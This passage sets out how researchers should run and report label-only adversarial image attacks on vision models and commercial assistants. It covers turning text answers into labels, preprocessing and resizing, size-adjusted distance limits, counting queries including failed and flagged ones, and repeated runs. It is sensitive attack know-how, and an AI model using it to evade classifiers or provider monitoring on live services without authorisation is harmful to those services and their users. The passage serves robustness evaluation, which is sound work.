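To run a label-only attack on a service that answers in text, researchers need a rule that turns the text into labels. An answer can change from "a tabby cat" to "a small striped cat" without changing the category. Researchers could ask the model to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", which gives the attack two clear labels. But the results would then depend on how the question is worded, and they would need a separate rule for refusals.

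Hu and colleagues found that some commercial models also return different results for the same query, so an attack would need extra queries to allow for false labels.

Models may also handle image size differently. One may shrink every picture to a fixed size, while another may keep the original scale and divide the picture into more patches. Uploading a larger picture could then change both how much detail the model receives and which pixels matter. A result from CLIP at a fixed input size therefore can't replace a test on an assistant.

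### What a pipeline test should report

A reader should be able to rebuild the preprocessing from the report, so it needs to give the upload size, the order of the steps, the software library and version, the interpolation method, whether antialiasing is on, and the point at which values are rounded. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* uses the phrase "inputs resized to 224 × 224" for Swin, but this doesn't specify whether the attacker changes the picture before or after resizing. For a commercial service, researchers should also give the date of the test and separate what the provider documents from what they inferred.

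The attack should submit real image files at every step, because rounding affects the probes and binary searches as well as the final image. Researchers should then decode the final file, measure its distance from the original upload, and submit it again to confirm that it is still misclassified. Images that fail this check should count as failures.

Distances need to be adjusted for image size, as in the success limit of √(0.001·d) used in the Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT papers, where d is the number of values in the image. The limit rises from 12.3 for a 224 by 224 colour image to 16.4 at 299 by 299 and 56.1 at 1,024 by 1,024, but the typical change it allows per value stays at about eight brightness steps. Researchers should also report the total distance and the largest change to any value.

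Query counts should include failed attacks. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images and RayS on 38.9%, although their successful attacks took similar numbers of queries on average (1,628 and 1,664). If every failed attack used all 5,000 allowed queries, GuidedRay needed about 2,800 queries per success and RayS about 9,500. Yuan and colleagues also report the number of queries needed for 20% of all attacks to succeed, which was 640 for GuidedRay and 1,329 for RayS.

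The query total should include the queries used to infer the preprocessing and choose the attack's settings. Researchers need to count flagged queries separately. They also have to define success in terms of the service's own labels and state whether a switch between two correct descriptions counts as success.

Researchers should repeat each attack with different random choices. Among the attacks compared with DPAttack on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 20.0% with a limit of 300 queries to 16.5% with 400. Extra queries shouldn't make an attack less successful, so the two figures probably come from separate runs. The difference is seven images out of 200, as large as some of the gaps between competing attacks. Testing more images reduces uncertainty about which ones are vulnerable, but measuring the effect of random choices requires repeated runs on the same images. On a live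 service, some of those runs should take place on different days, in case the provider has changed the system.
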